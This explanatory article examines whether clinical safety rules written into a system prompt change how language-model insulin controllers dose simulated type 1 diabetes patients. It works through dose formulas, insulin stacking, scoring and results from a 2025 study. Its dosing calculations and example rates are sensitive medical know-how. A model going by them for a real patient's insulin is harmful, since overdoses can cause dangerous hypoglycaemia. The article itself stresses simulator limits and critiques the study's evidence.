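# Do expert safety rules in a system prompt change a language model's dosing and control decisions?

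## How does a sentence in a system prompt reach an insulin dose?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes one of them. Researchers have begun to use these models as insulin controllers. At regular intervals, the model receives a patient's recent glucose readings and outputs a dose. The patient is usually simulated. Before the readings, the model also receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes once. These can include clinicians' rules, such as giving no insulin when glucose is low, allowing for insulin that has yet to act, and being cautious with large doses. Experiments are needed to show whether a model given such rules doses more safely than one without them, as one would expect.

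### Insulin and its delay

Insulin lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person needs to take it for life. *The Other Face of Insulin*, a 2022 review of overdose, describes the usual treatment as a slow background supply (basal insulin) plus rapid-acting doses (boluses) for meals and high glucose readings. A pump can supply both using only rapid-acting insulin, which it delivers at a low rate most of the day and faster at mealtimes.

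Too much insulin is usually a more urgent mistake than too little. Too little leaves glucose high, which does most of its damage over years, although a complete lack of insulin can become an emergency within a day. Too much lowers glucose, which the brain runs on, and can leave a person confused or unconscious within an hour or two. Insulin can't be removed once it is in the body, so the remedies are sugar and waiting. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the limit for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) at 70 mg/dL and for severe hypoglycaemia at 54 mg/dL, and they penalise lows more heavily than highs when training controllers.

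*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) quantifies the asymmetry with a standard risk index. The index converts a glucose value g into f(g) = 1.509 × (ln(g)^1.084 − 5.381) and scores the risk as 10 × f(g)². The score is zero near 112 mg/dL and about 8 at both 70 and 180, though 180 is much further from 112. A reading of 40 has a slightly higher risk score than a reading of 300.

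The usual summary of glucose control is time in range, the share of time that glucose spends inside a target band. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) lists it among the ways of assessing a patient's glucose control. The band is commonly 70 to 180 mg/dL, but *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of current language models on simulated patients, uses 4 to 8 mmol/L, or about 72 to 144 mg/dL. Its percentages are therefore lower than the common band would give for the same glucose curve.

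Calculating a dose requires two more quantities. The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin is expected to lower glucose. If it is 50 mg/dL, one unit eventually brings glucose from 200 to 150 mg/dL. Insulin on board is insulin from earlier doses that has not finished working. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, a 2018 description of a commercial device, gives a simple way to calculate it. If insulin acts for four hours and the person took 10 units two hours ago, 5 units remain, and the pump subtracts those 5 from any correction it suggests now. Without the subtraction, doses accumulate while earlier ones are still acting, which clinicians call insulin stacking.

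A straight line simplifies how insulin's effect declines. *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* puts the peak effect of rapid-acting insulin at about one hour, with a gradual decline over six hours. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* models insulin as passing through two compartments in turn, at a speed tuned to each patient, and gives a range of 2 to 8 hours for the duration of action. If the duration set in the pump is shorter than the actual duration, the pump treats insulin as gone while it is still working, and adds more.

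The pieces fit together in the calculator that *AIDCare*, a 2026 proof of concept for diabetes software, uses for meals:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The calculator never returns less than zero or more than a fixed maximum.

### One control step

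*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, 2026) describes automated insulin delivery as a feedback loop. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm computes an insulin rate, a pump delivers the insulin, the patient's glucose responds, and the sensor measures again. In the studies relevant here, a language model does all or part of the algorithm's job.

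Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, ran the loop on virtual patients, each a set of equations that simulates how one person's glucose responds to insulin and food. Every 15 simulated minutes, software writes out the glucose readings and insulin rates from the last four hours as text, with the time of each. The model receives this text after the system prompt. The baseline prompt contains only the task, a target of 70 to 140 mg/dL and the permitted rates, from 0 to 9 units per hour (U/h). The expert-rule prompt adds clinical guidance. The model replies with a number, and the simulator delivers insulin at that rate for the next 15 minutes, so a rate of 4 U/h delivers one unit. The simulator then computes the new glucose value and the loop repeats, for up to 64 steps, or 16 hours.

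The prompt's glucose target is narrower than the range Luo and Zhu use for scoring, which is 70 to 180 mg/dL. A patient at 164 mg/dL already counts fully towards time in range, but the prompt still calls for lowering their glucose. So even the baseline prompt leans towards giving insulin at levels where the score doesn't require any.

Sarkar writes the whole chain as four equations, one per link:

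1. x = T(s). Code turns the patient's state s into text x.
2. y ~ p(y | x). The model draws a reply y from its probability distribution over replies.
3. â = D(y). Code extracts the proposed dose â from the reply.
4. u = S(â, s). Code checks the proposal against fixed limits and passes u to the pump.

Only the second link involves chance or reading language. A rule in the system prompt can affect the pump only through the text the model reads at that link. The first link still affects how usable the rule is. Sarkar's sample text gives insulin on board as 2.5 units, and Li and colleagues supply an estimate at every decision. Luo and Zhu list past rates instead, so their models have to work out insulin on board from sixteen past steps before they can apply a rule about it.

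Luo and Zhu tested dosing in a simulator, SimGlucose, not on real patients. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes SimGlucose as an open-source implementation of equations from 2007, distinct from the commercial simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. SimGlucose omits illness, hydration and other factors that affect real people's glucose. In *DTN UK statement on large language models*, written for a British diabetes technology network, Street advises clinicians to warn patients against relying on AI for any insulin adjustments.

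### What counts as an effect

Let s be the state as the model sees it, p the system prompt and a the insulin rate. For a given s and p the model has a probability for every reply it could write. Adding up the probabilities of all the replies from which the software would extract the same rate gives the policy:

π(a | s, p)

This is the probability that the model chooses rate a in state s under prompt p. Li and colleagues use nearly the same notation, but replace s with the visible history and the model's notes on the patient. Their version reflects the fact that the model receives only readings and records, not the patient's true physiology.

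Now add one rule r to the prompt and change nothing else. The effect of the rule is the change in the distribution:

effect of r on a, in state s = π(a | s, p + r) − π(a | s, p)

In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 75 mg/dL, and under the baseline prompt the model chooses 0 U/h with probability 60%, 1 U/h with 30% and 2 U/h with 10%. A developer adds a rule against giving any insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL, and the probabilities become 95%, 4% and 1%. The average rate drops from 0.5 to 0.06 U/h, which is a large effect, but the model still breaks the rule one time in twenty. Over ten such decisions, if they are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden dose is about 40%.

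A rule can change the probabilities without changing the dose. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely continuation. In the example, that is 0 U/h with or without the rule, so the output would be the same. Luo and Zhu ran their models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

Unlike the definition, a full simulation does not hold the state fixed. Once the rule changes a single dose, glucose values differ between the two runs, so the model makes its later choices from different inputs. A difference in time in range at the end of the day therefore combines the rule's direct effect on each choice with the consequences of earlier choices. It also reflects all of the added text, so if a developer adds four rules at once, as in the expert-rule prompt of the 2025 insulin experiment,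 the result cannot be credited to any one of them.

### Influence, constraint and "prior"

A hard constraint, by contrast, is an external safety layer that acts after the model has finished, in Sarkar's fourth link. In the system of Lops and colleagues, ordinary code sets the insulin rate to zero whenever glucose is below 90 mg/dL, regardless of what the learned controller or the language model has proposed. If the code and the sensor work, the probability of a positive dose below that glucose level is exactly zero.

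Kwon and colleagues have both sorts in one system, which makes the contrast easy to see. Below 60 mg/dL their code blocks all insulin and forces the patient model to take carbohydrate. In less urgent cases it adds a bonus or penalty M to the log-probability of each action and then rescales:

new policy = softmax(log π(a | s) + M(s, a))

Because M is finite, a bad action becomes unlikely but never impossible. The same equation describes a written rule if M is the logarithm of the ratio between the action's probabilities with and without the rule. Kwon and colleagues choose their M, whereas a written rule's M depends on how training taught the model to respond to those words in that state, so it can be large, close to zero, or of the wrong sign. Writing "MUST" in capitals may make M larger, but it doesn't turn the rule into a constraint.

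Luo and Zhu call their expert rules prior knowledge, and "safety prior" is a reasonable, if loose, name for text that tilts a controller towards caution before it has learned anything about the case. In statistics, a prior is an explicit probability distribution, which data then revise by a fixed formula. Luo and Zhu used something closer to this in one of the small neural networks they trained for comparison. They made random exploration choose a zero dose with probability 0.569 and split the remaining probability equally among ten other doses. The strength of that preference is known, and training can weaken it. A sentence about caution has no such number attached, and it stays in the prompt unchanged from step 1 to step 64 as evidence comes in. How much it counts against sixteen new readings depends on the model.

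### Four kinds of rule

Luo and Zhu's expert-rule prompt contains safety thresholds for hypoglycaemia, guidance on insulin's delayed effect, cautions about high doses, and advice on estimating meals or exercise from indirect signs. These require quite different things of a model, although people tend to call them all "safety rules".

A threshold rule sets the answer by comparing a number in the input with a fixed limit. *t1d insulin sft v4*, a training dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face, contains system prompts with the line "Never dose if BG < 80" (BG is blood glucose). To follow this rule, the model has to find the latest reading and compare it with 80. Anyone with the log can check whether the model complied.

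To get a dose from a fact about delay, such as that insulin keeps working for hours, the model has to estimate how much earlier insulin remains, convert that into a future fall in glucose, and subtract that fall. Clinicians sometimes spare people this calculation by using a time threshold instead. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (2026) recommends a rapid-acting correction only if more than three hours have passed since the last rapid-acting dose. This rule is cruder than the calculation but much easier to follow.

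A general caution about high doses includes no number, and what counts as high depends on the patient. A rate that suits an adult could be dangerous for a child. The caution also isn't limited to particular situations, so it may lower doses after a big meal, when the patient needs a lot of insulin, as readily as it does overnight.

Unlike the other instructions, the instruction to infer hidden events can increase the dose. If the model attributes rising glucose to an unreported meal, more insulin is the sensible response. If the attribution is wrong, there is no meal for the extra insulin to cover, or the real problem goes unfixed. In one simulated case from Li and colleagues, a model repeatedly attributed high glucose to unreported food or changing needs when the pump's infusion site was leaking, and requested 60 boluses in three days. This did not cause low glucose. But an instruction to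 look for hidden meals encourages this kind of explanation, and whether it makes dosing safer depends on how accurate the model's guesses are.

### Why a threshold on present glucose is not enough

One of Luo and Zhu's virtual patients is a nine-year-old who starts the day at 164 mg/dL with no earlier insulin. The larger of the two models they compared on this case estimated a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a correction of about 1.1 units. Delivering that within one 15-minute step takes a rate of 4.39 U/h. The model rounded this to 4 U/h, which is unremarkable as a single decision.

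Suppose glucose then barely moves, and the model repeats the calculation and chooses 4 U/h for three more steps. Four steps at 4 U/h deliver 4 units. At 50 mg/dL per unit, that would eventually lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, more than the starting value of 164. The actual fall would be smaller, because glucose can't go below zero and because food and the body's own glucose production would offset some of it. But the dose is still far more than the child can absorb safely.

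The table works through the example to check whether a rule that stops insulin below 70 would have helped. The calculation leaves out those offsets, treats each unit as given at the start of its step, and uses the pump maker's assumption that insulin acts evenly over four hours.

| Minute | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin on board before any new dose (units) | New dose (units) | Below 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
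| 0 | 164 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 15 | 161 | 0.94 | 1 | No |
| 30 | 155 | 1.81 | 1 | No |
| 45 | 145 | 2.63 | 1 | No |
| 60 | 133 | 3.38 | 0 | No |
| 135 | just over 70 | 2.13 | 0 | No |
| 150 | 58 | 1.88 | 0 | Yes |

The model could obey the threshold and still give all four doses. The rule first applies at minute 150, when all four doses have been given and the 1.88 units still active can lower glucose by another 94 mg/dL. Real insulin acts more slowly at first than a straight-line model assumes, so the early readings would be even higher. Raising the threshold to 80 or 90 would not change any of the four dosing decisions, because the lowest reading among them is 145.

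The conclusion holds even if the model's own estimate of 50 mg/dL per unit is replaced with the 25 mg/dL in Luo and Zhu's reference calculation for this child. Four units would then lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, from 164 to 64. Luo and Zhu put the child's total need at 17.47 units a day, so the four steps deliver nearly a quarter of a day's insulin in an hour.

Subtracting insulin on board catches the problem at the second step. With a target of 110 mg/dL, a reading of 161 calls for 1.02 units. Since 0.94 units of the first dose remain active, only 0.08 are left to give, a rate of about 0.3 U/h instead of 4. Kwon and colleagues argue more generally that static rules often fail to prevent the delayed risks of stacking. Their system instead forecasts glucose for each candidate dose.

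A prompt can mention delay without the model doing that subtraction. Luo and Zhu looked at the same child again at step 7, after several doses and a meal, when glucose was within the safe range. Both models had the expert-rule prompt and reasoned in writing before answering. The smaller model proposed 2.84 U/h without referring to the earlier insulin. The larger one raised the rate from 2.5 to 3.0 U/h because of a brief rise between two readings, and its reasoning did not account for the accumulated insulin either.

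## Did written rules improve insulin control in the main experiment?

The experiment Luo and Zhu published in August 2025 is the most direct test of written dosing rules so far. Their language models scored higher with the expert-rule prompt than with the baseline prompt. The rules' effect on the doses is less clear, because the score depends much more on whether the virtual patient survives than on how well the model controls glucose, and the charts of insulin doses leave out the runs without rules.

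Luo's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), includes the same study as a chapter and prints both prompts in full.

### Patients, models and measures

SimGlucose has 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). Luo and Zhu used four from each group and ran 20 episodes per patient, which makes 240 episodes for each combination of model and prompt. In this simulator adults have the steadiest glucose and children the most volatile, so Luo and Zhu treat the three groups as easy, medium and hard. If glucose falls below 40 or rises above 500 mg/dL, the episode ends and the patient counts as not having survived.

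Researchers who use SimGlucose choose these limits themselves. According to *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023), the original program stops an episode below 70 or above 350 mg/dL. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set of simulated treatment tasks, used 10 and 600. A rule to stop insulin below 70 would never apply if episodes ended at 70, but with a lower limit of 40 it can help between 70 and 40.

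The simulator is also weakest at low glucose. SimGlucose implements the 2008 version of a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, according to *Global Deep Forecasting with Patient-Specific Pharmacokinetics* (2023). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) reports that hypoglycaemia in that version occurs either slightly less often or more often than clinical trials suggest, and that this mismatch led the developers to add a new component in 2013. The 2008 version is faithful at normal and high glucose.

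Luo and Zhu tested ten models from two 2024 families whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta's Llama 3 models ranged from 1 to 70 billion. Current models are far more capable. None of the ten was trained on the task.

Besides time in range, the study has two main measures. The survival rate is the share of episodes that last the full 16 hours. The normalised return is the total reward across all steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 100%. Luo and Zhu base their main comparisons on the return.

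### What the expert-rule prompt adds

The baseline prompt gives the task, the target, the permitted rates and one piece of clinical knowledge, that insulin lowers glucose with a delay. The comparison therefore doesn't test the effect of telling the model about the delay. Both prompts end with the same request for a number, with 0 as the example answer. That example might lower doses, but it would do so under both prompts.

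The expert-rule prompt keeps all of this and adds three blocks of text.

- **Hidden variables.** Food raises glucose and exercise lowers it. The model can't observe either directly, so it should estimate them from the time of day and the glucose trend.
- **Penalties and risks.** Glucose above 140 brings penalties, and glucose below 70 brings heavier ones. Below 40 or above 500, the treatment counts as a failure and the patient dies. High doses call for caution. Below 70, the model should stop insulin until glucose is above 70 again.
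- **Safety precautions.** The model should avoid overdosing and consider both accumulated insulin and its delayed effect. If uncertain, it should "opt for a lower or zero insulin dose".

Only the instruction to stop insulin below 70 specifies an exact dose. The line on accumulated insulin gives no duration of action or formula, so the model has to supply both. The advice for uncertain cases indicates which way to adjust the dose but not by how much, and with only four hours of readings, every case could reasonably count as uncertain.

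The block on penalties partly describes how Luo and Zhu score the model. A clinician's advice would not normally include the exact glucose values at which a simulation ends. Nothing in the baseline prompt indicates that 40 and 500 matter more than 45 and 450. Some of the improvement could therefore come from information about the scoring, and that part would not carry over to a real patient.

Two of the additions, the penalty above 140 and the hint about meals, favour more insulin, but the cautions favour less, so one can't tell from the text alone whether the average dose should go up or down.

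### The scores with rules

The expert-rule prompt raised the normalised return in both model families, more in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3. Luo and Zhu show this in one chart, which plots the return over all patients against model size. They call the improvement significant but do not give its size in numbers.

The table shows normalised returns from the thesis, in per cent, for the models with rules and for the best of the small neural networks trained for comparison. These networks learned to dose by trial and error in the simulator, a method called reinforcement learning.

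| Controller | Adults | Adolescents | Children | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained controller | 78.1 | 79.7 | 40.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 73.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 31.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.7 | 66.9 | 18.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.9 | 76.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.4 | 59.2 | 16.5 | 52.0 |

The scores for the two largest Qwen models are somewhat uncertain. Luo's text reports 62.3% for the 32B model, but the chart, read in the order of its legend, shows 62.3% for the 72B model and 58.1% for the 32B model. The table uses the chart's scores. Either way, models larger than 7B did no better overall than the 7B model.

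Seven of the ten language models beat the trained controller in adults, but none beat it in adolescents, in children or overall. Luo and Zhu describe the smaller models as comparable or superior to trained controllers, which is fair for adults but too favorable for adolescents and children.

Even the adult result is less impressive than it looks. The trained controller had been trained only on children. Luo and Zhu picked it because it had the best score over all the test patients, so a controller trained on adults might have done better in the adult column. Picking it by its test score also somewhat inflates its score in the overall column. By Luo's count, each controller trained for the equivalent of 200 full episodes, which is little for reinforcement learning.

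Small differences in the table mean little because there are only 12 patients. If one patient went from failing every episode with a score of 20% to surviving every episode with a score of 95%, the overall return would rise by about 6 points, which is more than the 3.3-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and the best trained controller. Luo computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling the results 1,000 times. If the resampling treated a patient's 20 episodes as independent, the intervals are too narrow for conclusions about patients in general.

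The scores by age group all come from the expert-rule prompt, so they don't show how much the rules contributed to the models' performance in adults. Qwen2.5-7B might have reached 94.3% in adults because of the rules, or it might have scored nearly as high without them, with the rules helping mostly in adolescents.

### Caution built into trained controllers

Luo and Zhu also tried to build caution into the trained controllers without using words. They tested two learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the reward that will follow each of 11 fixed insulin rates, from 0 to 9 U/h, and picks the rate with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to output a rate directly, which can be any value from 0 to 9 U/h.

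A DQN has to try random doses while it learns. In this experiment, 90% of its decisions were random at the start of training and 10% at the end. The average random rate is 4.5 U/h if all 11 rates are equally likely, but 2.1 U/h with the prior, the preference for a zero dose described earlier. Luo and Zhu also filled the early training data with low doses, of at most 1.8 U/h. The prior and the low doses affect only the data the network learns from, and after training it chooses doses using its own estimates.

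The table shows how each controller then scored over all 12 test patients, in per cent, depending on which patients it had trained on.

| Trained on | DQN without prior | DQN with prior | PPO without prior | PPO with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 27.7 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 35.4 |
| Adolescents | 53.2 | 52.3 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Children | 66.1 | 36.3 | 59.3 | 63.3 |
| All three groups | 61.2 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 62.6 |

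The same bias raised the DQN's score by 17 points after training on adults, lowered it by 30 after training on children, and made almost no difference in the other two cases. According to Luo, low doses keep an adult's glucose under control but leave a child's far too high, and the resulting penalties distort what the network learns.

That may be right, but Luo supports it only with returns, and the numbers for one child do not fit it well. The nine-year-old from the earlier example needs about 0.73 U/h on average. Random dosing with the prior delivers 2.1 U/h, which is still three times what this child needs, but random dosing without it delivers six times the need. For this child, the prior should have made exploration less dangerous. Chance is another possible explanation, since Luo and Zhu used only four random seeds and reinforcement learning results can vary widely between seeds.

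PPO changed by at most 4 points in either direction. One might conclude that caution makes little difference to this method, but it is doubtful that the PPO prior was cautious at all. The network produces a number z, and code converts it into a rate:

rate = 4.5 × (f(z) + 1)

The function f keeps the result between 0 and 9 U/h. Without the prior, f cuts z off at −1 and 1. With the prior, f is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that approaches −1 and 1 without reaching them. Luo considers this safer because it makes extreme doses harder to reach, but the formula does this at both ends of the range. When z is 1, the prior lowers the rate from 9 to 7.9 U/h, which is more cautious, but when z is −1, it raises the rate from 0 to 1.07 U/h. Because the curve never reaches −1, a controller with this prior can never switch insulin off completely.

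Luo also set the network's initial weights close to zero to keep its first doses close to zero. But the formula gives 4.5 U/h, half the maximum, when z is 0. Unless the code differs from the formula, PPO began with large doses in both versions, so the small changes in its scores are weak evidence about caution.

Luo and Zhu argue that the mixed results favour language models, because writing a rule in a prompt is much easier than redesigning exploration. They are right that it is easier, but the DQN results also show that a general preference for low doses can help or harm the same algorithm, and the expert-rule prompt contains such a preference.

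### How the return treats high and low glucose

To see what kind of change would raise the return, one has to look at the reward. Luo and Zhu base it on the risk index described earlier, which is zero near 112 mg/dL and grows in both directions. Each step earns

reward = 1 − risk ÷ 100

and an episode that ends below 40 or above 500 loses a further 100 points. The best possible total is 64, one point for each step. Luo sets the worst at −99.7, so that

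normalised return = (total reward + 99.7) ÷ 163.7 × 100%

If a patient's glucose stays at exactly 180 mg/dL, the risk is 7.7, so each step earns 0.923 and all 64 steps earn 59.1. Adding 99.7 gives 158.8, and dividing by 163.7 gives 97.0%. The table repeats the calculation for other glucose levels.

| Glucose held at (mg/dL) | Risk | Reward per step | Normalised return | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
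| 41 | 34.7 | 0.65 | 86% | 0% |
| 54 | 18.5 | 0.82 | 93% | 0% |
| 112 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 7.7 | 0.92 | 97% | 100% |
| 300 | 34.0 | 0.66 | 87% | 0% |
| 499 | 78.9 | 0.21 | 69% | 0% |

These are reference points, not predictions, because real glucose curves are never flat. The calculation assumes one glucose value per step, a full 64 steps, and a reward that matches the formula in the paper. The thesis refers instead to the reward in *DTR-Bench*, which uses a logarithm of the risk. That reward has no upper limit, so it can't have a maximum of 64. The paper's formula gives exactly 64 for a perfect episode, so the experiment very likely used that one.

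A patient held at 300 mg/dL all day scores only 10 points less than one held at 180, although time in range drops from 100% to 0%. A patient held at 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia, scores 93%. Failure lowers the score far more. An episode with perfect glucose for 63 steps and failure on the last one scores only about 39%, while the worst possible episode without failure, with glucose just inside the upper limit for 16 hours, scores 69%.

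No episode can score between 39% and 69%, so the average scores limit how many patients can have survived. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model with the highest overall score, averaged 20.3% in children with the safety rules in its prompt. An episode scores at least 69% if the patient survives, so at most 29% of the children can have survived. The limit was half for Qwen2.5-14B, the best language model in children, and six in ten for the best trained controller. In adults, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.3%, which is possible only if at least nine in ten patients survived.

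The averages do not show whether the children's glucose went too low or too high. For a cautious rule, that direction is the most important fact about the failures, because smaller doses prevent deaths from glucose below 40 but can cause deaths from glucose above 500.

### Why smaller doses alone could raise the return

In an invented example, a model with the baseline prompt holds glucose at 150 mg/dL in eight of ten episodes. In the other two it gives too much insulin, and glucose falls below 40 mg/dL. The eight good episodes each have a return of 99% and the two failures at most 39%, so the average return is at most 87%. A developer then adds a rule that makes the model give less insulin at every glucose level. Glucose stays at 250 mg/dL in all ten episodes, and none of them fail. The average return rises to 91%, but time in range falls from about 80% to zero.

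It is reasonable for the score to put survival first, since two fewer deaths in ten would justify a good deal of high glucose. But the model in this example has only become less likely to give insulin. It has not learned to stop insulin near 70 or to subtract earlier doses, yet a developer looking at the return would see the same improvement as from a model that had followed the rules.

A controller that never gave insulin would score at least 69% if every patient's glucose stayed under 500 mg/dL for 16 hours. That is higher than the best language model (62.8%) and the best trained controller (66.1%). Some patients would probably go over 500, since they eat during the day and make little or no insulin of their own. But Luo and Zhu report no zero-dose run, so we can't tell how much better or worse their controllers scored than giving no insulin.

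Luo and colleagues had made this kind of check in an earlier paper, *DTR-Bench*, where they compared trained controllers with three trivial policies, which gave random doses, no drug or the maximum dose. On SimGlucose with patients who differed from one another, four of the twelve learning algorithms scored below the best trivial policy. The top algorithm, a DQN, averaged −145 against −183 for that policy, but its scores had a standard deviation of 97. The reward and failure limits differed from those in the later experiment, so these figures can't be applied to it, but they do show that a trained controller can be a weak baseline on this simulator.

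Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a similar point in *Position*, a paper that calls for re-examining reinforcement learning in treatment decisions. They found that random policies sometimes outscored trained ones, depending on the reward and the method of evaluation. The language-model experiment would have benefited from similar comparisons, with one program that gave no insulin and another that gave a fixed low rate. These would have taken almost no effort to run, and would have shown how much of the gain from the rules a program with no rules could get by giving less insulin.

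### The missing dose comparison

The doses Luo and Zhu recorded could settle much of this, but they chart them only for runs with the expert-rule prompt. For those runs, they plot the insulin rate against time and against current glucose for Qwen2.5-7B and 72B, and the average dose, time in range and survival rate across model sizes. These charts compare the prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning, which is a separate question. Runs with the baseline prompt appear only in the chart of overall returns.

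The paper does not show whether the rules lowered doses. With the rules in place, the models gave children less insulin than adults or adolescents, which is at least the right direction. The 72B model matched its doses to glucose even without step-by-step reasoning, and Luo and Zhu attribute this to the model's own understanding of how insulin works. However, the prompt in those runs already contained warnings about high doses, low glucose and accumulated insulin. Without the corresponding baseline runs, one can't tell whether the model's dosing reflected such an understanding or those warnings.

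Several changes in dosing could have produced the higher returns. If the models followed the rule for low glucose, their doses would have dropped to zero below 70 and stayed about the same elsewhere. If they took earlier insulin into account, they would have given less soon after a large dose, even at a high reading. If the cautions made them generally reluctant, doses would have fallen everywhere, including after meals. If the hint about hidden food had the most influence, doses would have gone up when glucose was rising, which could have kept some patients from going over 500. Doctors would want the first two changes and worry about the third. For the fourth, they would want to know how often the model was right to raise the dose.

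The instruction for low glucose would be the easiest to check, by counting in the logs how often each model gave insulin at a reading below 70 with each prompt. If the count was already close to zero with the baseline prompt, the rule had nothing to correct, and the improvement must have come from other parts of the text. Luo and Zhu do not report this count for any model.

Luo concludes in the thesis that language models can absorb clinical knowledge "through prompting alone". The returns support only the narrower claim that this block of text raised this score for these 12 virtual patients. The broader claim would require evidence that doses change in the situations the rules describe.

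Adding the baseline runs to the existing charts of dose against time would help only in part, because patients who fail drop out of the averages. In one chart for the 72B model, so few results remain at some points that Luo and Zhu could not draw a confidence interval, according to the caption. If the rules kept more fragile patients alive, the later part of the curve would include patients missing from the baseline curve. The average dose could then differ between the prompts even if the model treated every reading the same way.

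## What happens when the model also reasons step by step?

Luo and Zhu charted insulin doses with and without step-by-step reasoning, so this comparison shows how the models' dosing differed, which the comparison with and without rules does not. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, models that wrote out their reasoning gave more insulin. Patients spent more time in the target blood sugar range, but severe low blood sugar became more common and fewer patients survived. The prompt contained the expert rules throughout, including warnings about high doses and accumulated insulin.

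### Results by model family and size

Luo and Zhu kept the system prompt the same but changed the closing instruction. They now told the model to analyse the patient's condition step by step and then give its dose between two tags, so that software could find the number.

Reasoning generally raised the normalised return in Llama 3 and tended to lower it in Qwen2.5. Luo and Zhu looked more closely at Qwen2.5 alone, at a temperature of 0.7, which had given better results than 0. The models often dosed too aggressively when they reasoned. More readings fell in range while glucose was stable, but severe lows increased, and survival and the return went down.

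Time in range can improve while the return gets worse because a death lowers the return so much. If extra insulin brought nine of ten patients from a steady 250 mg/dL down to 180 but killed the tenth, time in range would rise from zero to at least 90%, yet the average return would be no higher than before. A second death would lower it by about 6 points.

Time in range may also understate the harm. Luo and Zhu average it over the steps of an episode. If the average covers only the steps that took place, a patient who spends six hours in range and then dies quickly gets a nearly perfect score.

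For the larger Qwen2.5 models, the paper gives several accounts that do not quite agree:

- In the comparison of prompts across sizes, reasoning hurts most in models with more than 10 billion parameters.
- In the detailed charts, larger models reduce the harm because they reason better.
- In the analysis of the 72B model, reasoning brings doses closer to clinical guidelines and does not significantly raise the risk of lows.
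- In the discussion, larger models reduce the harm without eliminating it.

Most of these statements are consistent, since an increase in severe lows can be real and still too small to be significant. But the claim that models above 10 billion parameters suffered most conflicts with the others. Perhaps reasoning badly hurt the 14B and 32B models and barely changed the 72B model. The charts may also cover different runs, since the detailed ones use only a temperature of 0.7 and the caption of the chart comparing model sizes doesn't include a temperature. The harm to the 7B model is fairly well supported, but for the larger models even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

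Luo and Zhu do not explain why Llama 3 gained. Perhaps reasoning raises doses in both families, and Llama 3 had been giving too little insulin. With the rules alone, Llama 3 70B scored about 10 points below Qwen2.5-72B, so it had more room to improve. But they chart doses only for Qwen2.5, so this explanation is a guess.

### The condition Luo and Zhu did not run

The lower scores in Qwen2.5 could mean that reasoning weakened the rules. They could also mean that reasoning lowers scores by itself and that the rules limited the drop. Distinguishing these explanations requires four sets of runs: neither rules nor reasoning, rules alone, reasoning alone, and both. Luo and Zhu ran all of these except reasoning alone, in which a model reasons step by step with the baseline prompt.

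Let Y be a model's average return. The interaction is the effect of reasoning when the rules are present minus its effect when they are absent:

interaction = [Y(rules, reasoning) − Y(rules)] − [Y(reasoning) − Y(neither)]

Suppose a model scores 50% with neither the safety rules nor step-by-step reasoning, 60% with the rules alone, and 55% with both. The table shows three scores it might get with reasoning alone. All the numbers are invented.

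| Return with reasoning alone | Effect of reasoning without rules | Effect of reasoning with rules | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −20 | −5 | +15 | The rules limit the harm |
| 45% | −5 | −5 | 0 | Reasoning does the same harm either way |
| 60% | +10 | −5 | −15 | Rules and reasoning work against each other |

All three rows fit the same three measured scores, but a developer would draw different conclusions from each. In the bottom row, adding the rules to a model that already reasons makes it worse, while in the top row, removing them would be a serious mistake. Many current models reason before they answer by default, so developers often have to choose between reasoning with rules and reasoning without them, which the experiment did not compare.

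### Reasoning about meals

Luo and Zhu also tried a longer instruction, in which they asked the model to work out hidden facts about the patient. SimGlucose records that a meal took place, but not in words, so the model had to infer the meal's effect from the glucose curve. They also encouraged it to estimate the patient's total daily insulin or correction factor.

Adding step-by-step reasoning to the rules did not significantly improve any measure at any model size. In the two smaller Qwen2.5 models in this test, return, time in range and survival were all lower than with the rules alone, and doses were higher. The largest model scored about the same with the meal instruction as without it.

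The smaller models did worse with the meal instruction than with ordinary reasoning, which increased time in range somewhat along with insulin. With the meal instruction, the models gave more insulin but time in range fell, so much of the extra insulin must have come at the wrong times or in the wrong amounts.

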